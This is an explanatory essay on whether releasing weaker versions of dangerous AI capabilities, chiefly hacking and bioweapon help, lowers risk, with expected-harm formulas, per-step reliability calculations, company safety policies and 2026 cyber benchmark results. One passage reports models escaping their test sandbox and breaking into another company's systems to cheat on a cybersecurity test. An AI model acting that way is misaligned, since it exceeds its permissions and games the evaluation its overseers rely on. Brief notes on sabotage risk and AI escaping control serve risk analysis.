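# Whether a weaker version of a dangerous AI capability is less risky

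## What a weaker version is and what counts as risk

Some abilities of AI systems, such as breaking into computers or giving competent advice on making a biological weapon, could cause serious harm if a person misuses them or the system uses them badly. Developers now often release a model that has less of such an ability, or that answers certain requests less well. They reason that less of a dangerous ability means less danger. This is plausible and in many cases correct, but it depends on assumptions about who uses the model, for what, and what happens when an attempt fails.

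A developer whose newest model is very good at breaking into software can release that model, release a weaker one, or release nothing. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos Preview model from the general public and gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive work (Anthropic, 2026). In July it released Claude Opus 5, which SecurityWeek reported is nearly as good as Anthropic's strongest model at spotting software flaws but well behind at writing working exploits, the programs that use those flaws to break in. Whether releasing a weaker model is safer depends on what "weaker" and "safer" mean, and on whether the alternative is releasing the stronger model or releasing nothing.

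A *dangerous capability* is an ability of an AI system that could cause serious harm if someone misused it or the system used it badly. Carter Musheno's 2026 guide for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, counts a skill as dangerous only when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". Musheno pictures a ladder leading up to a gate, which is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor. The actor already has some rungs, such as expertise, money, equipment and access, and an AI system adds some of the missing ones. A model that explains uranium enrichment may add a rung for a state with centrifuges, but it adds next to nothing for a person without any.

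The *full version* of a capability is the highest level the developer could supply, and a *weaker version* is any lower level. Neither term refers to risk. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) treats capabilities as sources of risk, not as risks themselves, because harm also depends on what attackers do and how vulnerable their targets are.

### Four ways of being weaker

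A lower *ceiling* means the model cannot do the hardest tasks. For example, it can break into a small web shop that runs out-of-date software but not into a well-defended bank. Lower *reliability* means it succeeds less often at the same tasks, getting into the web shop on three attempts out of ten when the full version manages nine. A narrower *range* means it cannot do some of the steps. It may find flaws but be unable to write the exploit. Less *autonomy* means it needs a person's help. The full version may work as an *agent*, a system that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little or no approval of individual steps. The less autonomous version proposes a command, and somebody has to run it, read the error message and ask again.

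Low capability and low reliability need not occur together. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models as agents and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. They also note that a less capable system can be highly reliable within the limits of what it can do.

A loss of reliability matters less if the attacker can retry a failed step. Suppose a break-in takes five steps and the model gets each one right two times in three. If a single mistake ends the attempt, the break-in succeeds about 13 percent of the time. If the attacker can try each step up to three times, and the tries are independent, it succeeds about 83 percent of the time.

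Versions that are weaker in different ways can get the same test score. Suppose a test has 40 hacking tasks, 20 on finding flaws and 20 on exploiting them, with five very hard tasks in each group. An operator may step in during the test, and a success counts either way. Version A solves all the flaw-finding tasks, including the very hard ones, every time and without help, but fails all the exploitation tasks. Version B never solves the very hard tasks, and it solves the other 30 two times in three, only when an operator corrects it along the way. Both versions score 50 percent, but they differ in ceiling, reliability, range and autonomy. An expert who already writes exploits and needs only new flaws to use gets more from Version A. A patient beginner probably gets more from Version B, because it can both find and exploit flaws.

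*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) compares four models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Their accuracies are within 2.8 points of each other, but the shares of problems they solve reliably differ by up to 11.1 points. Which model is better therefore depends on whether the user needs success every time or, like an attacker who can keep trying, needs only one success.

A system with a lower average score can still be better at the skill that matters. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proves that this can happen with any weighted average of two or more skills. For example, suppose the critical skill is writing exploits and it has a quarter of the weight. A system that scores 0 on it and 1 on everything else averages 0.75. A system that scores 0.6 on every skill averages only 0.6, but it is the greater concern because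 it is better at writing exploits.

Developers have several means of producing a weaker version:

- They can offer an older or smaller model, which is usually weaker at most things at once.
- *Data filtering* leaves hazardous material out of the training data, so that the model has less chance to learn it.
- *Unlearning* is further training meant to remove knowledge that a model already has.
- *Fallback* passes a risky request to a less capable model instead of refusing it; according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, a request to that model for an exploit may go to the older Opus 4.8.
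- A developer can have the model give deliberately poorer answers, as Anthropic did with some requests to Claude Fable 5 until protests led it to a visible fallback, a reversal that Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* recounts.
- Taking away tools, such as internet access or the ability to run code, leaves a model that can advise but not act.

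Data filtering mainly narrows the model's range, and taking away tools mainly reduces its autonomy. Fallback and limits on tools are outside the model, so they offer no protection with an *open-weight model*, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

### Expected harm, worst-case risk and accidents

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm. One way to combine them is *expected harm*, the sum of possible harms, each multiplied by its probability. Another is *worst-case risk*, the probability of a catastrophe, counted separately from frequent smaller harms. The threshold for a catastrophe is a convention. California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI models, sets it at more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, as Jackson and colleagues report.

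Expected harm and worst-case risk can move in opposite directions. Suppose, with invented figures, that releasing the full version leads to 200 ordinary break-ins a year at $1 million each, and to a 1 percent chance of a $10 billion disaster. Expected harm is $200 million plus $100 million, or $300 million. The weaker version cuts the chance of disaster to 0.1 percent, but it reaches more people, who use it carelessly, so ordinary break-ins rise to 350. Expected harm is now $350 million plus $10 million, or $360 million, which is a fifth higher even though worst-case risk has fallen by nine tenths.

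The choice of measure is partly a question of values. Some industries set a separate limit on disasters. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*). Rabanser and colleagues similarly keep safety out of their overall reliability score for agents, because an average would hide the risk from a system that behaves safely 99 percent of the time and causes catastrophic harm in the remaining 1 percent.

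*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes the severity of agents' failures as heavy-tailed, which means that most failures are benign and a few are catastrophic. Rare events can then make up most of the expected harm, so a long record of small mishaps is weak evidence about either measure.

Harm can also come about through *misuse*, where a person sets out to do harm with the system's help, or by *accident*, where no one intends harm but the system goes wrong or people trust it when they should not. An accident can still involve a dangerous capability. In July 2026, as CSIS recounts, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to get information that helped them cheat on the test, though no one had asked them to attack anybody.

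*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes competence-based hazards, which arise when a system succeeds at something people do not want, from incompetence-based hazards, which arise when it tries and fails to do something they do want. This is different from the distinction between misuse and accidents. An able agent can cause an accident by carrying out an unsafe plan well, and an attempt at misuse can go wrong, as when someone trying to make a poison makes a mistake and injures the neighbours. The damage done by a harmful attempt that does not achieve its aim is the *harm of failure*.

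Weakening a capability should reduce the harm from the AI succeeding at a task, but it may leave the harm from failure unchanged or increase it. Wisakanto and colleagues expect competence-based hazards, which come from success, to cause the larger harms. This favours weaker versions, at least where catastrophe is the main concern.

The risk from an imperfect tool depends a lot on whether people can tell when to trust it. *Calibration* is how closely the confidence of a system or person matches how often they are right. When a calibrated system is 80 percent confident, it is right 80 percent of the time. *Overreliance* is accepting a tool's output more often than its accuracy warrants. A weaker version that is less accurate but sounds just as confident makes overreliance more likely.

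### When lower capability means lower risk

Risk is *monotone* if lowering the capability, anywhere between the full version and none, never increases risk. Risk need not fall at a constant rate. If an attack becomes feasible only at a certain level of capability, as with Musheno's gate, risk jumps at that level and is flat on either side. A reduction that doesn't go below that level leaves risk unchanged, but risk is still monotone because no reduction increases it.

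Risk may also rise with capability, peak somewhere in the middle and then fall towards the full version, perhaps because a partly capable system fails in harmful ways that a more capable one avoids. In that case, a modest cut to the full version's capability raises the risk. A cut lowers the risk only if it goes far enough past the peak that risk falls below the full version's level.

This graph is a simplification. It has one axis for capability, but a version can be weaker in ceiling, reliability, range or autonomy. Risk could keep rising as autonomy increases, but rise and then fall as reliability increases. The graph also has one line for risk, but expected harm and worst-case risk may follow different curves.

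### Safer than what?

Some risk exists even if the developer releases nothing, because people break into computers without AI. It therefore matters whether a weaker version is being compared with the full version or with no release, and the two comparisons are easy to confuse. Suppose yearly damage from break-ins is 100 units with no release, 120 with the weaker version and 150 with the full version. Risk is monotone in this example, so the weaker version is safer than the full one but more dangerous than no release.

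The right comparison depends on what the developer would otherwise have done. Releasing the milder version prevents 30 units of damage only if the developer would otherwise have released the full one. If it would have held the model back, releasing the milder version adds 20 units.

Comparisons with stronger models affect decisions about safeguards. Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 5 safeguards similar to those of Opus 4.7 and 4.8 because it judged Sonnet 5 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than Mythos 5. That is a reasonable way to choose safeguards, but it does not measure how much risk Sonnet 5 adds compared with a world without it.

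Risk modellers estimate *marginal risk*, the risk that a system adds to what already exists. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk without language models, using historical frequencies, case studies and expert review, and then estimates how much the models add. The paper acknowledges that this works differently for loss of control, which has no baseline without an AI system. For misuse, experiments can help estimate marginal risk. An uplift study measures *uplift*, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with the resources they had before.

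"None", however, means only that this developer releases nothing. People can still use other models, search engines and human experts. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says that an open-weight model adds minimal risk if it merely repeats what is already cheap and accessible elsewhere. It also warns that a comparison on release day does not settle how much harm may follow, since users can later retrain the model and strip its protections.

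A baseline that includes other AI models also rises with each release. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects to relying on it for that reason, especially for open-weight models, which no one can withdraw once they are released. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls the danger a "boiling frog" scenario. If ten releases in a row each add 5 percent to the risk left by the one before, each increase looks minor, but the total risk grows by 63 percent.

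A weaker version can also be riskier than both a stronger version and no AI at all. *The Competence Shadow* (2026), a theoretical work on AI assistance in safety engineering, gives a threshold that an assistant must exceed to avoid making the analysis worse. When an AI system writes most of a list of possible failures and people only edit it, the system's quality limits the quality of the list, however good the people are. Suppose an engineer working alone finds 80 percent of the hazards in a design, a weak assistant finds 60 percent, and a strong one finds 95 percent. If the engineer only tidies the assistant's draft, the final list will cover about 95 percent of the hazards with the strong assistant but only about 60 percent with the weak one, which is fewer than the engineer would have found alone.

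## The argument that weaker means safer, and what it assumes

AI companies already base release decisions on the argument that a less capable model is less dangerous. Their safety policies set *capability thresholds*, levels of ability above which a model needs stronger safeguards before the company releases it or, in some cases, trains it further. A model below every threshold needs fewer safeguards, because the company treats the model's inability as the main reason to think it safe.

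Capability thresholds stand in for risk. Koessler and colleagues consider limits on risk itself more principled. A company might, for example, refuse any release that raises the chance of a major cyberattack by more than half a percentage point. But estimates of risk are still very unreliable, whereas companies can test what a model can do. They therefore recommend that companies use limits on risk to help decide where to set capability thresholds, and then rely mostly on those thresholds. This is sensible as long as risk never falls as capability rises. Otherwise a model below the threshold can be more dangerous than one above it.

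### Who relies on the argument

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one if a well-funded team could use it in place of a rare specialist, one of perhaps a few hundred in the world, to develop a new weapon with consequences like those of COVID-19 or worse. Other thresholds cover sabotage by AI systems and the automation of research.

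Anthropic relies most openly on a system's inability to do harm when it discusses sabotage. It recommends that developers make a strong argument that their systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. While the risk is merely plausible, Anthropic accepts that this argument may "rely heavily on capability limitations". Once the risk is harder to rule out, it expects developers to add other evidence, such as monitoring of the systems' behavior and signs that they have no tendency to deceive.

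Anthropic may be close to that point. In February, under an earlier version of the policy, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was below its threshold for automated AI research. It added that confidently ruling out that the model had reached the threshold was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It also published a separate report on the model's sabotage risk.

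OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two capability levels. A model with *High* capability significantly adds to existing ways of causing severe harm, and a model with *Critical* capability opens up an unprecedented one. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said that, until then, its "models' own limitations" had given it confidence that they were safe to deploy.

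A footnote extends this reasoning to derived models. If OpenAI fine-tunes or compresses a model that is below the High threshold, or trains another model to imitate it, the resulting model ordinarily needs no additional safety measures unless there is reason to think it is significantly more capable. OpenAI thus assumes that any model no more capable than a safe one is also safe.

In August 2026 OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model it had yet to release. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it cited preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the Critical threshold. By then the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework and had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, according to The Free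 Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

A developer can have reason to think a model safe even if it has a dangerous capability. OpenAI notes that reducing risk generally does not require reducing capability, since a developer can also train a model to refuse, monitor how people use it, or limit access to users it trusts. In practice, developers combine these methods with weakening the capability. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) describes training models to give the general public high-level explanations of sensitive biology without the detail that a novice would need to misuse it. OpenAI plans to give vetted institutions more helpful models. The public therefore gets a weaker version of the capability, even if the underlying model has the full capability.

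The idea is older than these policies. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed controlling an AI by *stunting* it, which means running it on slow hardware, limiting its memory, or keeping information from it. He had in mind a system that might turn against its makers, not people misusing a tool.

Bostrom himself acknowledged the problem of finding a level of stunting that leaves an AI both safe and useful. An AI stunted too little may still be clever enough to find a way to make itself more intelligent and escape control, while one stunted too much can do little that ordinary software cannot. Withholding information may not be enough either, because a very intelligent system might work out a lot from very little. On this account, danger still rises with intelligence.

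### Five premises and a formula

Spelled out, the argument that a weaker version is less risky than the full one has five premises:

1. Cutting the capability lowers the chance that a harmful attempt succeeds.
2. The number of harmful attempts does not rise.
3. A failed attempt does less harm than a successful one.
4. Protective uses of the capability do not lose more than harmful uses do.
5. People and AI agents adjust to the lower reliability, for instance by checking more.

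If all five hold, and neither a success nor a failure becomes more harmful in itself, the weaker version is safer. If one of them fails, the weaker version may still be safer, because the others can make up for it. A formula for expected harm from misuse shows by how much:

R = N[pS + (1 − p)F] − B

Here R is the expected harm over some period, such as a year. N is the number of harmful attempts, p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, S is the average harm of a success, and F is the average harm of a failure. B is the harm that protective uses prevent, for example when defenders use the model to find and repair flaws in their own software.

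To see what happens when p changes, rearrange the part in brackets. It equals F + p(S − F), so

R = NF + Np(S − F) − B

Only the middle term contains p. Suppose p falls by d while N, S, F and B stay the same. Then R changes by −Nd(S − F). Since N and d are positive, R falls if S is greater than F, stays the same if they are equal, and rises if F is greater.

The term NF is the harm that would remain even if every attempt failed. Weakening the model reduces this harm only if people make fewer attempts or their failures become less harmful.

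Suppose, with invented figures, that a success does 10 units of harm, a failure does 1, and nobody uses the capability for protection, so B is 0. The full version leads to 100 attempts a year, and half of them succeed. The weaker version cuts the success rate to 5 percent. Without AI, there would be 50 attempts a year, and 2 percent would succeed.

| Case | N | p | Harm from successes | Harm from failures | R |
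|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full version | 100 | 0.5 | 500 | 50 | 550 |
| Weaker version | 100 | 0.05 | 50 | 95 | 145 |
| Weaker version, released widely | 1,000 | 0.05 | 500 | 950 | 1,450 |
| No AI | 50 | 0.02 | 10 | 49 | 59 |

With the same number of attempts, the weaker version reduces expected harm by about three quarters. If wide release brings ten times as many attempts, expected harm is more than two and a half times that of the full version. Both versions then lead to 50 successful attacks, and the extra harm comes entirely from the weaker version's 950 failed attacks.

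The break-even point is at about 380 attempts, so the number of attempts has to grow almost fourfold before the weaker version becomes the riskier one. If failures did no harm, it would have to grow tenfold to make up for a success rate that is ten times lower. The more harm failures do, the fewer extra attempts it takes to cancel the benefit of the lower success rate.

Compared with no AI, however, the weaker version adds 86 units of harm even without wide release. Suppose the developer weakened it further, until it gave attackers no better chance than the 2 percent they would have had anyway, but its release still prompted 100 attempts instead of 50. R would be 118, twice the figure for no AI. A tool that is useless to attackers can therefore still add risk if it encourages more attempts. This effect would probably not last, since many attackers would notice that the tool did not help.

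### How plausible the premises are

A weaker tool makes success less likely, almost by definition, but only if the developer weakens something the attempt depends on. An attacker who needs help only with the easy steps is unaffected when the model gets worse at the hard ones.

Test scores can therefore fall without much effect on p. In March 2024, TIME reported on a test of hazardous knowledge from the company Scale AI and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. Experts wrote its 4,157 multiple-choice questions. The researchers also tried an unlearning method on two openly available models. The larger model's score fell from 76 to 31 percent on biology and from 46 to 29 percent on cybersecurity. Guessing would score about 25 percent. On a broad test of general knowledge, the model's score fell only from 73 to 69 percent.

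Alexandr Wang, who founded Scale AI, argued that a system with a low enough score is "very likely" safe. But a high score does not show that a system is dangerous. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, got 82 percent of the biology questions right, but research at the time suggested that it was no more useful to a would-be bioterrorist than the internet. If that was correct, removing this knowledge from GPT-4 would have greatly lowered its score while barely reducing the risk.

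This asymmetry suits capability thresholds, which rely only on the claim that a model without the relevant knowledge is safe. Even applying that claim depends on a test that can show the knowledge is absent. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology pointed out to TIME that it is easy to check whether a model readily answers questions, but much harder to check whether the information is gone.

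A lower ceiling can also reduce S. If the weaker version can break into a small shop but not a bank, the attacks that succeed do less damage on average. Holding S fixed in the formula then understates the benefit of weakening the capability.

Weakening a capability could reduce or increase the number of attempted attacks. Some would-be attackers will give up on a tool that keeps failing. But a developer that considers the weaker version safe has reason to offer it to more people, including some it would not have trusted with the full version.

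In some cases, the full version increases the number of attempts. OpenAI counts a model as High in cybersecurity if it removes the bottlenecks that keep people from running attacks at scale, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI is concerned partly about the volume of familiar kinds of attacks. Reducing autonomy enough to restore those bottlenecks lowers N as well as p. In the example, if the weaker version led to 60 attempts instead of 100, R would be 87 instead of 145.

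Failed attempts usually do less harm than successful ones, because an attacker who wants to do harm counts harm as success. This assumption is less reliable when the attacker wants something else, such as money. For example, faulty ransomware can destroy files that the victim could have paid to recover if the ransomware had worked. If F in the earlier example were 12 instead of 1, R would be 1,100 with the full version and 1,190 with the weaker one.

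For protective uses, the amount of harm matters, not the percentage. In the example, weakening the model reduces the harm from attacks by 405 units. If the full version also let defenders prevent 500 units of harm and the weaker one only 50, weakening the model would raise R from 50 to 95, because the 450 units of lost protection would exceed the 405-unit reduction in harm from attacks.

When a capability prevents more harm than it causes, weakening it can increase risk even if both amounts fall by the same percentage. If a capability causes 550 units of harm and prevents 700, its net risk R is −150. A weaker version that halves both amounts causes 275 and prevents 350, so R rises to −75. Something like this is possible when attackers and defenders search for the same flaws, because a weaker model finds fewer of them for either side.

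Developers cannot easily remove only the harmful uses of a capability. According to TIME, the unlearning method significantly reduced performance on virology and computer security, which people need to know to defend against diseases and break-ins. The researchers did not apply the method to chemistry, partly because they judged dangerous chemical knowledge to be much more closely tied to general knowledge of chemistry.

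The formula leaves out accidents, for which the premise about adjusting to lower reliability matters most. Suppose people rely on a model 10,000 times a year for tasks where a mistake would do damage. The full version is wrong 2 percent of the time and its users catch half of the errors, so 100 get through. If the weaker version is wrong 10 percent of the time, users have to catch nine errors in ten to keep the number at 100. If they still catch half, 500 get through. An agent that works without supervision has to catch its own errors, and a less capable agent may be worse at this too.

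The companies' frameworks require only part of the argument, because they concern only the most severe harms. Ordinary accidents and most failed attacks fall far short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm, so for its purposes F is close to zero. That leaves the number of successful attempts, N times p. The companies' version is therefore easier to defend, but it still depends on how many people try. In the table, the full version and the widely released weaker version both lead to 50 successes.

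It also depends on a good estimate of p, which is hard to get for attacks that have never happened. OpenAI acknowledges that its biology assessments rest on hard-to-test assumptions about how someone would make a weapon, and that the assessments cannot definitively predict real-world misuse.

### Why long tasks favour the argument

Weakening a model reduces risk the most when the harm requires a long series of steps. Suppose a task has 20 steps, all of which must succeed, and each succeeds independently with the same probability. The chance of completing the task is that probability raised to the power of 20. If each step succeeds 95 percent of the time, the whole task succeeds about 36 percent of the time. At 90 percent per step, it succeeds about 12 percent of the time, and at 80 percent, only about 1 percent.

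Cutting the success rate per step from 0.95 to 0.8 is a drop of about a sixth, but it reduces the chance of completing all 20 steps by 97 percent. A developer could therefore remove nearly all of a model's ability to carry out a long and catastrophic task while leaving it useful for short ones.

This matters for expected harm as well as for worst-case risk. Suppose there are 100 attempts at a one-step attack that does 1 unit of harm and 100 attempts at a 20-step attack that does 1,000, and failed attempts do no harm. If each step has a 0.95 chance of success, the expected harm is about 35,900 units, almost all of it from the 20-step attacks. At 0.8, it is about 1,200. The expected number of successful one-step attacks falls only from 95 to 80, but they made up less than 1 percent of the expected harm at 0.95.

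If catastrophes take many more steps than petty crimes, this is a strong reason to expect weaker models to be safer. It also means the developer doesn't need to know which step is critical, because making the model slightly worse at every step is enough.

### What happens when steps are not independent

The calculation assumes that one error ends the attempt, but retries can make up for much of the lost reliability, as they did in the five-step break-in. The next table gives the chance of completing all 20 steps if the attacker cannot retry, if they notice half of the errors and retry those steps once, and if they notice every error and retry each failed step once.

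| Reliability per step | No retries | Half of errors noticed | All errors noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 36% | 59% | 95% |
| 0.9 | 12% | 32% | 82% |
| 0.8 | 1% | 8% | 44% |

If an attacker notices every error, the weak model with one retry per step completes the task more often than the strong model with none. When both models can retry once per step, the strong model is about twice as likely to succeed as the weak one, down from about thirty times as likely when neither can retry. With a second retry per step, the weak model completes the task 85 percent of the time.

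The benefit of weakening a capability therefore depends on how easily an attacker can detect a failure. A failed computer command often produces an error message within seconds, and trying again takes very little time or effort. A laboratory mistake may go unnoticed until the end of the procedure, when the materials are gone and the attacker does not know which step to repeat. The 20-step calculation applies better to tasks like this, where mistakes are hard to detect.

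Repeating the whole task has a similar effect, even if the attacker can't repair any individual step. At a reliability of 0.8 per step, a 20-step task succeeds about 1 percent of the time, but an attacker who can run it 100 times has a 69 percent chance of at least one success. The extra runs increase N in the formula. A 1 percent success rate is therefore not much of an obstacle to an automated attack that costs little and carries little risk of arrest.

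Errors can also go together. An average reliability of 0.8 per step is compatible with very different chances of completing the task:

- The model may always succeed at 16 of the steps and never at the other four, perhaps because its training data left out what it would need to know. It then completes the task 0 percent of the time, and retrying does not help.
- The model may get everything right in 80 percent of runs and everything wrong in the rest, perhaps because it sometimes misunderstands the task at the start. It then completes the task 80 percent of the time.

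Suppose a task has 20 necessary steps, and a weakened model always fails at four of them and never fails at the other 16. It can't complete the task alone. A model with the same average reliability but independent errors would succeed about 1 percent of the time. Average reliability alone is therefore a poor guide to whether a cut has removed a dangerous ability. Data filtering is attractive because a model that can never do certain necessary steps looks safest, but it protects only while an attacker can't get those steps elsewhere. Someone who can get the four missing steps from a human expert or another model will complete the task every time, because the weakened model can always do the rest.

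Developers can avoid some of these problems by testing whole tasks under conditions that favour the attacker. OpenAI tests its models at their highest settings, uses versions that almost never refuse, and adds the best available *scaffolds*, which are programs that give a model tools and let it check its own work. Such a test can include retries, so it measures something much closer to p than a score on separate questions does.

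The result can still go out of date. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what people may get a model to do, because scaffolds and other techniques keep improving. In the 20-step example, a scaffold that caught every error and allowed one retry per step would raise the weak model's success rate from 1 percent to 44 percent, without any change to the model. A company can respond by adding safeguards or withdrawing the model, unless the model is open-weight.

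## How much cutting a capability weakens it

The argument's first premise is that cutting a capability lowers the chance that a harmful attempt succeeds. In 2026 several developers released models whose hacking ability they had limited, and some published test scores that can be used to check this premise. The cuts lowered scores by amounts ranging from less than one percentage point to about 80, depending on the method and the task tested.

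### Leaving out practice at hacking

A language model first learns to predict a huge body of text. The developer then trains it further, partly by *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts tasks, a program scores the results, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. These tasks can include breaking into a test server, which builds hacking skill. The simplest way to make the model less skilled at hacking is to leave such tasks out, though it still picks up some skill from general text about security and from programming tasks.

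When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it said it had experimented during training with ways to "differentially reduce" the model's cyber abilities, which means lowering them while leaving its other abilities intact. Opus 4.7 solved 48.6 percent of the expert-level hacking tasks used by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, while the withheld Mythos Preview solved 68.6 percent, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. But Opus 4.7 was less capable in general, so the 20-point gap cannot be attributed to the experiment alone. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 52.4 percent, which suggests that Opus 4.7 was still about as good at hacking as other strong models of the time.

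The evidence on Claude Opus 5, from July, is much more detailed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model says the company did not deliberately train it on cybersecurity tasks. It compares Opus 5 with its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and with Mythos 5, then Anthropic's strongest model. Anthropic switched off its safeguards for these tests, so the scores reflect the models' abilities rather than their refusals.

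One test uses software from 228 open-source projects that Google's OSS-Fuzz service checks for bugs. The model gets a starting point in the code but no hint about where a flaw might be. It scores 0.2 if it finds a flaw and causes a memory error, and more for each further step towards control of the program, up to 1.0 for a complete exploit that takes full control.

The Firefox test gives the model 50 categories of crashes that an earlier Claude model had already found in the browser, so the model doesn't have to find the flaws itself. It has to turn one into a working exploit, and gets five attempts for each category. ExploitBench likewise supplies 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. CyScenarioBench tests whether a model can carry out a whole operation on a simulated network, including recovering from its own errors.

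| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: targets on which it found a flaw | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz: complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox: complete exploits in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| ExploitBench: complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| CyScenarioBench: operations completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

Opus 5 is practically level with Mythos 5 at finding flaws but clearly behind at exploiting them. In the Firefox results, it started almost as many exploits as Mythos 5 but finished far fewer. Opus 5 got at least partway to an exploit in 218 attempts and finished 60 percent of those, while Mythos 5 got that far in 225 and finished 98 percent. Opus 4.8 got that far in 172 and finished 13 percent.

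An attacker needs to be able to find software flaws and exploit them. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence on Mythos Preview by the research group Epoch AI, concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. It found that the clear advance was in exploiting them, where Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend. Skill at reading code may bring with it most of the ability to find flaws, while building reliable exploits takes something more.

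A lack of cyber training may not fully explain Opus 5's shortfall. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs* reports that Anthropic presents the shortfall as deliberate. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi accepts that the lack of training is part of the explanation but suspects that model size is also key, because larger models gain most on the most complex tasks. Settling this would require comparing Opus 5 with an otherwise identical model that had received the training.

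### What general progress gives back

Even without that training, Opus 5 built six times as many Firefox exploits as Opus 4.8, and about fifty times as many on ExploitBench. The Decoder reports that the UK institute regards hacking skill as increasingly a by-product of general gains in autonomy, reasoning and programming. If so, leaving out the training slows the growth of hacking skill but doesn't stop it.

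Comparing Opus 5 with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld in April, shows how fast this can happen. R&D World's *How Opus 4.8 compares to Claude Mythos and GPT 5.5* reports that Mythos Preview found flaws on 76.7 percent of the OSS-Fuzz targets and produced a complete exploit in 70.8 percent of the Firefox attempts. Opus 5 found flaws on 79.4 percent of the targets and produced a complete exploit in 52.4 percent of the attempts. Less than four months after withholding Mythos Preview, Anthropic was offering everyone a model with no deliberate cyber training that was slightly better at finding flaws, though worse at exploiting them.

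Even the gap in exploiting may not matter when a model carries out a whole attack. The UK institute runs a simulated attack on a company network called The Last Ones, which has 32 steps and around 20 machines. It estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts in the institute's first tests, and a newer version later completed it in 6. An early version of Opus 5 completed it in 8. The institute judged Opus 5, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 similarly capable of attacking small company networks with weak security, in findings that Anthropic reproduces in the system card.

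The institute builds these networks with weaknesses that are common in practice, such as outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. An attacker can make substantial progress by combining known weaknesses, without writing the difficult exploits that the Firefox test requires. That probably explains most of the difference between the two sets of results. Reducing a model's ability to write exploits lowers its chance of success against a modern browser, but may do little to protect a badly maintained office network.

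However, the networks have no active defenders. On one with basic protections, Opus 5 looked somewhat weaker than the Mythos models. It reached step 22 of 23, further than any earlier model, but completed fewer steps on average and was less consistent in the later stages.

The gap between the two model lines soon closed. On 1 September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reported that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all its cyber tests. Opus 5.5 came out three weeks later and matched or exceeded Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test covered in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5. The Opus line's shortfall had lasted about two months, whatever Anthropic included in or left out of Opus 5.5's training. thezvi had predicted in July that keeping the model small and leaving out cyber training "won't work for long".

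### Filtering what the model reads

Data filtering goes further than leaving out practice, because it also removes material from the text the model learns from. The developer decides what counts as hazardous, and software then finds and deletes it from the training data, using keywords or a smaller model that classifies each document. A filter that is too narrow lets hazardous material through, while one that is too broad deprives the model of ordinary programming knowledge. The developer has to get this right before training, since correcting a mistake later can mean repeating an expensive training run.

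The Chinese company Moonshot AI provides the cleanest measurement of what filtering achieves. While developing Kimi K3.1 Pro, a very large open-weight model announced in October 2026, it noticed that hacking material had got into two stages of training. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* identifies these as *mid-training*, a later round of learning from text, and reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed the material from both stages and kept the general programming content.

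It then compared the model with a similar version without this treatment, on a test of finding and exploiting software flaws. The Indian Express reports that the filtered model scored 81.0 percent and the other scored 90.5 percent. This comparison mostly isolates the effect of the cut, unlike the one between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.

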